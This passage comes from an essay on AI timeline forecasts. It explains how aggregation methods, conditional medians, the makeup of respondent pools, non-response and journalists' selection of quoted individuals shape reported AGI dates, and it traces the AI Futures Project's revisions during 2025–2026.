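| Skeptic | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Mean | 20% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 65% | 78% | 90% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2053 and the median in 2043. A newspaper could report either year as the group's forecast. The median of the three people's own 50% years is also 2043, because our respondent is in the middle either way.

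The two methods also respond differently when someone changes their mind. Suppose the skeptic comes to agree with our respondent about every year. The mean for 2033 rises to 23% and the mean for 2043 to 57%, so the mean reaches 50% in about 2041, twelve years earlier than before. The median stays at 2043. If our respondent changes her mind instead, the median moves with her until one of the others becomes the middle person.

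In this example the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations in the survey. The mean rises early because a few people are confident that the milestone is close, and it approaches 100% slowly because others think it is very far away. The median leaves out most of this disagreement, so it gives a narrower range of dates.

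When each person's probabilities are averaged, the spread of the resulting distribution has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's expected dates.

A wide combined curve could come from a group in which everyone is unsure, or from one in which each person is sure of a different date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts. The panel's median forecast for AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 was 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

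ESPAI's published graphs make this disagreement easy to miss. The shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average itself, and it is narrow because the survey has many respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about HLMI and FAOL, reanalyzed them using his flexible curves and the median, and compared the result with the original method's.

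| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey thus supports a 50% year of 2047, about 2110 (the organizers' own figure for FAOL is 2116) or 2073. Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from pooling, since Adamczewski's method gives 50% years very close to the published ones when applied to each milestone separately. The effect of the median is clearer in the 80% column. The pooled 80% year is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though adding the much later FAOL answers should make every date later.

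More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight when he pooled them. Without this adjustment, the HLMI question would have had about 69% of the weight and the pooled date would have been earlier. He prefers a pooled figure because most papers that cite the survey give only the HLMI date, although his count of these papers covers only the first two pages of Google Scholar results.

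He is much less sure about the median, and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". The FAOL answers show one weakness of the median. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents give a probability near zero and many others give one near 100%. If 52% of a group is in the low cluster and 48% in the high one, the median is close to zero. If 3% of the group then moves from the low cluster to the high one, the median jumps to nearly 100%, while the mean rises by only about three percentage points. A small change in who answers the survey could have the same effect.

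A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change lowers the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is attractive if a person who says 0.1% means 0.1%. But many ESPAI respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the result. Adamczewski could not use this method without replacing the extreme answers with arbitrary milder ones.

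No method is correct for every purpose, but measuring a trend requires using the same method for both surveys. Müller and Bostrom reported a median year of 2040 for their version of high-level machine intelligence. The closest match in the 2023 ESPAI is the median answer from its fixed-probabilities group, which was 20 years, or 2043. That is three years later, and ESPAI's stricter definition could account for the difference. Using ESPAI's 2047 figure, which comes from a different method, would make the gap seven years.

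### Choosing a point on the curve

The year read from the finished curve depends on the probability chosen. The organizers calculated that the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both years accurately summarize the same forecast, but they can move in opposite directions from one survey to the next.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
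| 10% year for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% year for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% year moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% year moved two years later. For FAOL, the 50% year moved about two decades earlier and the 10% year moved one year later. Someone who followed only the 10% year would have concluded that AI researchers were becoming slightly more cautious.

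A single forecaster's new curve crosses her old one when she becomes more certain about the date. If she decides that HLMI is very unlikely in the next few years but quite likely in the decade after that, her new curve starts lower and then rises more steeply.

A group's 10% year and 50% year can depend on different people. In the three-person example, the optimist contributes about 17 percentage points (50/3) of the 20% average for 2033. Suppose she lowers her figure for 2033 to 25% and leaves her later figures alone. The average for 2033 falls to 12%, so the group's 10% year moves later. Suppose the skeptic also raises his figure for 2053 from 1% to 31%. The average for that year rises to 60%, and the group's 50% year moves from 2053 to about 2048. The two years move in opposite directions because one person now expects HLMI later and another expects it sooner.

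Something like this may have happened among ESPAI's respondents, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm it. The passage of time also matters, because the 2016 survey's 10% year was only two years away by the time of the 2023 survey.

Adamczewski recommends always reporting at least two points on the probability curve. He summarizes the pooled results as a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two points are harder to fit into a headline than the 50% year alone (2073), but they show how uncertain the forecast is and would reveal a change in the curve's shape that the single year would hide.

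### Medians that assume AGI will arrive

Some published medians leave out the possibility that the milestone never comes. For example, the LEAP experts' median year of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Let p be the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and let G(y) be the probability that it arrives by year y, given that it arrives before 2100. The ordinary, unconditional probability for any year before 2100 is then

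F(y) = p × G(y).

With p = 0.8, the three published years correspond to unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year with an unconditional 50% chance must satisfy

0.8 × G(y) = 0.5, so G(y) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

The answer is the year when the experts' conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065). A straight line between those two points gives the middle of 2057. The true curve is probably a little steeper at first, since the forecast takes 11 years to go from 25% to 50% and 15 years to go from 50% to 75%. A smooth curve through the 25%, 50% and 75% points gives 2057.

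The adjustment grows quickly as p falls. At p = 0.6, the unconditional median is at the 83% point of the conditional forecast, which for LEAP's experts would be after 2065. Below p = 0.5, there is no unconditional median before 2100.

ESPAI's 2047 does not assume that HLMI will arrive, so LEAP's 2057 is a fairer comparison than its 2050. Using 2057 widens the gap between the two surveys' dates from three years to ten, although their definitions still differ.

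Another reason the figure of 2057 is approximate is that it comes from multiplying the panel's median answers to two questions, and those medians may come from different people.

| | Probability of AGI before 2100 | Probability by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | Unconditional probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panelist C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
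| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, twice the true median of 20%. If B and C swapped their answers in the second column, the three products would be 81%, 40% and 8%, and the shortcut would be exactly right. The shortcut works when the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That seems plausible for a panel of AI forecasters, so 2057 is a reasonable estimate, but calculating the real figure requires the individual answers.

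Conditional medians are particularly risky for measuring trends. If LEAP's experts raised their probability of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 90% and left their conditional forecast unchanged, the published median would stay at 2050 while the unconditional one moved from 2057 to about 2053. The published median can even move the wrong way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100. If AGI arrives this century, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is then 30/50, or 60%, so her conditional median is before 2050. A year later she raises the two probabilities to 35% and 80%. She now thinks AGI is more likely by both dates, but the conditional chance of arrival by 2050 has dropped to 35/80, or 44%, and her conditional median has moved past 2050.

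## Who is asked

Two surveys can use the same definition, question format and rule for combining answers and still produce different forecast years because different people answered them. The one-off surveys from 1972 to 2018 are especially hard to compare because nearly every team asked a new kind of group.

### Changing respondents, 1972 to 2018

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He gave almost no other details. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London. Michie based his article on those lectures, but his description of the poll doesn't mention them. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, he may not have run the poll himself.

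The respondents seem to have had only five options: 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the results as percentages, with 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50, but the column adds up to only 62, so these are probably numbers of people. In that case the median respondent chose 50 years, or 2022. This figure is coarse because someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out.

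The next survey listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) came 33 years later. Bainbridge questioned contributors to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might converge. Few of them worked in AI. In 2006, the organizers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, polled an audience ranging from founders of the field to graduate students. In 2007, the futurist Bruce Klein collected 888 answers online from people AI Impacts can identify only as his "friends". All three surveys asked when human-level AI would arrive without mentioning a 50% chance, so respondents may have had another level of confidence in mind.

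Most surveys between 2009 and 2012 sampled people with a special interest in AGI. The AGI-09 and AGI-11 surveys sampled attendees of the annual AGI conference. Sandberg and Bostrom polled a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, whose attendees overlapped with those of AGI-09. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, about half of whom worked on AGI. Müller and Bostrom then surveyed four groups, the largest of which came from two AGI conferences.

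Later surveys sampled mainstream AI researchers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than human-level AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared AI researchers, roboticists and readers of a news website. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached attendees of two large conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and a smaller one on human-level AI (HLAI).

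| Year | Survey | Number of respondents | Who they were | 50% year or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | Computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 2022 |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | Contributors to reports on converging technologies | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | 123 | Attendees of a Dartmouth anniversary conference | After 2056 |
| 2007 | Klein | 888 | A futurist's online acquaintances | 2030–2050 |
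| 2009 | AGI-09 | 21 | AGI conference attendees | 2040 |
| 2011 | AGI-11 | 60 | AGI conference attendees | None listed by AI Impacts |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | Attendees of a machine intelligence conference | 2050 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel | 37 | Experts, about half of them in AGI | 2035 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Four groups, 42% from AGI conferences | 2040 |
| 2016 | Etzioni | 80 | Fellows of an AI association | After 2041 |
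| 2017 | Walsh | 200 | Authors at two AI conferences | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh | 101 | Robotics experts | 2065 |
| 2017 | Walsh | 548 | Readers of a news website | 2039 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 2074 |

The trend in these dates depends on which years are compared. The date falls by 45 years from 2005 to 2013, from 2085 to 2040, but rises by 34 years from 2009 to 2018, from 2040 to 2074. Over the whole period, the respondents changed from people mostly outside AI to AGI enthusiasts and then to mainstream researchers. The milestone also changed, from passing the Turing test in the 2009 figure to doing 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do in the 2018 figure. The 2018 figure also comes from an aggregate curve, while the median of the individual answers was 50 years, or 2068.

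Walsh's survey is the easiest to compare with an earlier one because he reused Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence. His AI experts gave 2061, 21 years later than the 2040 of the earlier survey, although he had thought that recent advances in deep learning might have brought the date closer. He had suspected that AGI researchers had strongly influenced Müller and Bostrom's result, and only 29 of the 170 responses to their survey came from leading AI authors. Those 29 gave a median of 2050, which is 11 years earlier than the date from Walsh's AI experts.

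Walsh's answer format may explain some of the rest. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". He interpolated his 2061 figure between 2050 and 2075, which means slightly fewer than half of the AI experts chose 2050 or earlier. His respondents had also just judged whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation, which may have affected their answers.

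### Groups that answered the same question

Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups the same question within about six months, so differences between the groups' answers can't come from the wording or from several years of AI progress.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
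| Philosophy and theory of AI conference attendees | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence members | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The four groups nearly agreed on the 10% year, but the AGI group's 50% year was eight to ten years earlier than the others'. Readers of AI Impacts' catalogue could miss this difference, because its row for the most-cited authors gives the figures for all 170 responses (2022, 2040 and 2075), probably by mistake.

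Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a larger gap in 2018. They used a regression to compare attendees of the HLAI conference with those of ICML and IJCAI, adjusting for job, region and gender. The HLAI attendees gave significantly earlier dates for four of the five milestones, and their ranges were narrower. For a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, the HLAI coefficient for the logarithm of the 50% forecast was −0.774. If the logarithms are natural, the HLAI attendees' forecasts were about e^(−0.774) = 0.46 times as long. For example, if an ICML attendee expected to wait 50 years, a similar HLAI attendee would have expected to wait 23.

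AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be optimistic about timelines. Those who think AGI is achievable soon are more likely to choose the field, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers may also know something that other AI researchers don't, because they work on the problems most relevant to the forecast, so the gap between the two groups' estimates doesn't show which group is right.

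Early dates are also common among people with no expertise. The non-experts in Walsh's survey gave a median of 2039, 22 years earlier than the AI experts' median. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article may have attracted people already impressed by AI.

Forecasts differ even among researchers who publish at the same venues. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports no significant effect of citations or years in the field. The cause of the regional difference is unclear, but a survey that recruited more researchers from Asian universities would probably report an earlier date.

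### The AI Digest survey and ESPAI

Two more recent surveys could easily be mistaken for a large change of opinion. In October 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% year of 2047 for HLMI. Little more than a year later, the median was 2030 among 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI. That survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), mainly asked for predictions about AI progress in 2025.

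Some of the 17-year gap comes from differences in the question and the method. AI Digest asked about machines that can do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers, so its milestone excludes physical work. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results, left out the word "cognitive" and took the milestone to include robotics. The 2030 figure is the median of the years by which each respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance. The comparable figure for ESPAI's fixed-probabilities group is 2043, which reduces the gap to 13 years.

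AI Digest's respondents were very different from ESPAI's. ESPAI invites published researchers, while AI Digest advertised its survey on Twitter, through its mailing list and through its staff's networks, and several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts with their followers. About 27% of AI Digest's respondents did not report any professional or academic experience in AI, and only about 15% reported more than five years. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

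Only a tenth of AI Digest's respondents put their 50% year after 2040, while at least half of ESPAI's fixed-probabilities group did. Progress during 2024 and the exclusion of physical work may explain part of this difference, but much of it is probably due to who answered. A firmer estimate would require asking ESPAI's population AI Digest's question.

The median predictions of AI Digest's respondents for AI test scores at the end of 2025 were mostly close to the results. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that their accuracy on the tests would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it by 2030, so the results give little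 reason to prefer the earlier date.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and people who answered afterward generally predicted higher test scores. Of the forecasters on the leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. These were different people, so the announcement may have changed opinions or drawn in people who already expected rapid progress.

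### The arithmetic of composition

When a survey averages its respondents' probabilities, it is possible to calculate how much a change in the mix of people contributes. Suppose the respondents fall into groups, and s_g is the share of respondents who belong to group g. If F_g(y) is that group's average probability of AGI by year y, the overall average is

F(y) = Σ s_g × F_g(y).

Suppose AGI researchers give a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and other AI researchers give 20%. AGI researchers make up 20% of the respondents in the first survey and 50% in the second.

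First survey: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 20% = 28%

Second survey: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%

The rise of 12 percentage points is purely a composition effect. With two groups, that effect is the change in one group's share times the difference between the groups, or 0.30 × 40 = 12.

In real surveys, the shares and the beliefs usually change together. The total change can be divided as follows, where Δ means the change between the surveys and a bar means the average of the two:

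ΔF(y) = Σ Δs_g × F̄_g(y) + Σ s̄_g × ΔF_g(y).

The first sum is the effect of changed shares, and the second is the effect of changed beliefs. Suppose that in the second survey the other AI researchers also raise their probability from 20% to 30%. The overall average then rises 17 points to 45%. The difference between the groups averages 35 points over the two surveys, so the changed shares contribute 0.30 × 35 = 10.5 points. The other researchers' average share is 65%, so their change of mind contributes 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points.

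A change in the mix of respondents can also hide a real change in their forecasts. Suppose both groups raise their probabilities by 10 points, to 70% and 30%, while the share of AGI researchers falls from 50% to 20%. The overall average drops from 40% to 38%, even though both groups now expect AGI sooner.

An overall median can't be calculated from group medians in this way. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average of the four groups' median 50% years, weighted by the number of responses, is about 2045, but the median of all 170 responses was 2040, the same as the AGI group's. An overall median depends on how many people in each group answered earlier or later than a given year, which can't be worked out from the group medians. Someone with the individual answers can recalculate the median for a different mix of people, but no general formula splits a change in the median into a part due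 to the groups' shares and a part due to their beliefs.

The formula also applies only to the probability for a particular year. A change in the year when an averaged curve reaches 50% can't be split exactly, but it can be estimated roughly when the groups are fairly close. If the share of ESPAI respondents with Asian degrees rose by 20 percentage points, the 11-year difference would make the HLMI date about 2 years earlier (0.20 × 11 ≈ 2). That is much less than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023.

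These calculations work only for groups that the organizers recorded. If they didn't ask respondents whether they worked on AGI, nobody can tell from the survey results whether the share of AGI researchers changed.

### People who do not answer

The mix of respondents can differ greatly from the mix of people invited. AGI conference attendees made up 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted but gave 42% of the responses, because 65% of them answered and most people in the other groups didn't. Attendees of the AGI and philosophy conferences also knew the surveyors, who had organized or hosted the events. Müller and Bostrom told the most-cited authors in their invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who found the idea far-fetched. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part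 and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. One gave a later date than the median for their group, and two gave earlier dates. These answers provide no evidence that non-respondents expected AI later, but three are too few to rule it out, especially since the other 25 people declined again.

ESPAI's organizers recruited respondents more systematically. In 2023 they reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have less reason to join or refuse. But it also named some of the organizers and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so it wasn't completely neutral.

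The organizers also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. Of these characteristics, only being in Asia had much connection with the date respondents gave for HLMI. If 40% of the invitees were in Asia, they would make up about 34% of the respondents, and correcting for that difference would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier.

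Few respondents seem to have been AI forecasting enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI gave a median 5% risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the survey's risk estimate, but it doesn't directly show whether they influenced the dates forecast for HLMI.

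Such checks can't show whether people who ignored the invitation hold different opinions from similar people who accepted it. Two professors of the same age, country and citation count may still differ in whether they find questions about AGI interesting or silly. In 2024 the organizers gave people a link to explain why they were declining, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them cited concerns about the effects of such research.

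The composition formula shows how much this could matter. Let r be the response rate, F_R the average probability among respondents and F_N the average that non-respondents would have given. The error from counting only the respondents is

F_R − [r × F_R + (1 − r) × F_N] = (1 − r) × (F_R − F_N).

ESPAI's respondents, 15% of those invited, gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the non-respondents would have given 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%, and the published figure would be 8.5 points too high. Without any assumption about the non-respondents, that average could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Ruling out even the implausible extremes requires a judgment about human behavior.

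In its defense of ESPAI's methods, AI Impacts contrasts ESPAI's 15% response rate with the 4% rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI researchers, which was 53% larger. It adds that O'Donovan and colleagues don't seem to report trying to reduce or measure non-response bias. The higher response rate alone reduces this bias only slightly. If respondents and non-respondents differed by 10 points in both surveys, the error would be 9.6 points at a 4% rate and 8.5 points at a 15% rate. ESPAI's vague invitation and payments help more if they also narrow that gap. A high response rate also can't correct for an unusual group of invitees, such as the AGI conference attendees, 65% of whom responded.

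A constant error has little effect on a measured trend. If respondents' average probability is always 8.5 points too high, every survey gives too early a date, but the error cancels out when one survey's probability for a given year is subtracted from another's. ESPAI's response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but this would barely change the error. If respondents' average probability were always 10 points higher than nonrespondents', the errors would be 7.9, 8.3 and 8.5 points.

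A change in who chooses to respond is more serious. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and brought AI far more public attention. Suppose respondents and non-respondents had agreed in 2022, but by 2023 the people who expected HLMI soon had become more eager to answer, opening a 10-point gap. The survey would then show a rise of 8.5 points that had not occurred among researchers as a whole. Near the middle of ESPAI's 2023 curve, that error would make the 50% year about five years too early, or somewhat more. The organizers' comparison of respondents with non-respondents in 2023 can't test for such a gap because it covers their backgrounds, not their opinions. An error of that size would account for a large part of the 13-year drop in the HLMI date, though probably not all of it.

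## Which individuals are quoted

Many claims that AGI timelines have shortened are based on named individuals who now give an earlier date than they used to. Each of those people may really have changed their mind while the wider group's estimates stayed the same. Survey organizers know whom they invited and how many people answered, but a journalist who collects the opinions of well-known people has no invitation list, so nobody can tell who is missing.

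### How a list of names can create a trend

Changed forecasts make the news more often than repeated ones. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's longer timeline produced headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists two forecasters who have kept their estimates steady. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has expected human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 since 2001. A third early forecaster in the footnote, the roboticist Hans Moravec, moved his estimate from 2010 to 2040. A reader who followed only these three would conclude that timelines had not shortened.

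Suppose 100 people each revise their AGI date by a random amount. The revisions average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, so the group as a whole has not moved. A reporter then interviews the ten people whose dates moved earlier by the most. In a normal distribution, the most extreme tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations from the mean, so these ten people have shortened their timelines by about

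1.755 × 5 ≈ 8.8 years.

All ten changed their minds, and the reporter can quote them accurately, but another reporter could find ten people in the same group whose forecasts moved later by 8.8 years.

A reporter can create a drop even without looking for people who changed their minds. Picking the people with the shortest timelines today is enough. Suppose a group's forecasts averaged 2050 some years ago and still do, with a standard deviation of ten years both times. The correlation between people's old and new forecasts is 0.6, which means that those who expected AGI early still tend to, but not perfectly. The best estimate of a person's old forecast is then

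old forecast = 2050 + 0.6 × (new forecast − 2050).

Someone who now says 2035 is 15 years below the group's average of 2050. In the first round, that person probably said 2041, only 9 years below the average. An article about such people would make AGI seem six years closer, although the group's average never changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People who said 2035 in the first round would now say 2041 on average, so an article about them would make timelines seem to be getting longer.

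Career choices strengthen the selection, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work at an AI company, and reporters have more reason to quote them once they do. Legg already held his forecast when he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Kokotajlo's median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland tried to allow for this selection in 2021. He assumed that people interested in AI were "selected for short timelines" and put his own median at about 2060.

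Forecasters also influence one another. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives several examples. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. In November 2026 the mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard an interview with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview "adds further fuel to this process".

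Agreement among people who learn from each other is weaker evidence than it looks. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters all have a correlation of c with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

independent forecasters. With five forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Five people who read the same reports and talk to one another may therefore provide little more information than one or two.

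### One team's forecasts from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has published enough dated forecasts to show a series of real revisions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. They set the main events in 2027 because Kokotajlo considered it the most likely single year. His median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and other members of the team had later medians, as one of them explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten.

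In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other two milestones are the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A corrected model and slower progress than in the scenario |
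| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First forecast for this milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in autonomous coding |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research |

The team's forecast lengthened in the winter of 2025–26 mostly because the team corrected its own model. With Lifland's settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027, and the new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five added years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained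 a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. Changes to other settings added the last year, and the team attributed only about 0.6 of that year to AI progressing more slowly than expected.

The size of the change also depended on whose settings the model used. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog said the median had moved from 2027 to 2031, one of Lifland's co-authors replied that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

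In April 2026, new evidence played a larger part. The model relied on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues added results from new AI systems and switched to METR's updated method. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long this task length takes to double from five and a half months to four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would have to manage, from three years to one. Both men's median AGI forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier.

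The August update added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, illustrated the second with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. An automated coder would correspond to a speed of about 20, or a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, reaching that level takes

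5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees had implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo chose five partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose opinion he respects. With 3.6 months the answer would have been November 2027, so his colleagues' opinions added about half a year to this calculation.

Kokotajlo became more confident because the fuller versions of all three methods gave him similar dates. But the team acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views. They also changed what they were forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that from then on their dates would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The team had not been clear about this before, and some members had already been assuming it. The new assumption could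 therefore explain a small part of the shortening in their timelines between April and August.

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. The team now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

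The change of milestone in November does not explain the revision. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything an automated coder can, so it should not arrive first. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030. If he now expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, his date for the automated coder must have moved at least two years earlier.

### How Kokotajlo's AGI date became 2034

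In October 2026, after two updates had brought Kokotajlo's AGI dates closer, a news site published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January because AI was developing "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*.

Those two words come from a post Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025. He said the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". He gave the date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". By January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030.

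In an earlier report, TechCentral.ie gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously. Voss gave the same dates for these milestones in the body of the article, but the headline and opening gave 2034 as the date for AGI. Kokotajlo did mention 2034 in the Project's December 2025 post as a possible date for the automated coder. That date came from a variant of the model in which AI's abilities grow more slowly, and he did not adopt it as his forecast.

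The date for superintelligence probably wasn't Kokotajlo's either. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had treated the default dates on its website as his, when the site was using Lifland's settings. It also objected that reporters had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with medians in the new one. Both mistakes made the change look bigger. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but the change in the headline was seven years.

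### Who moved in November 2026, and who didn't

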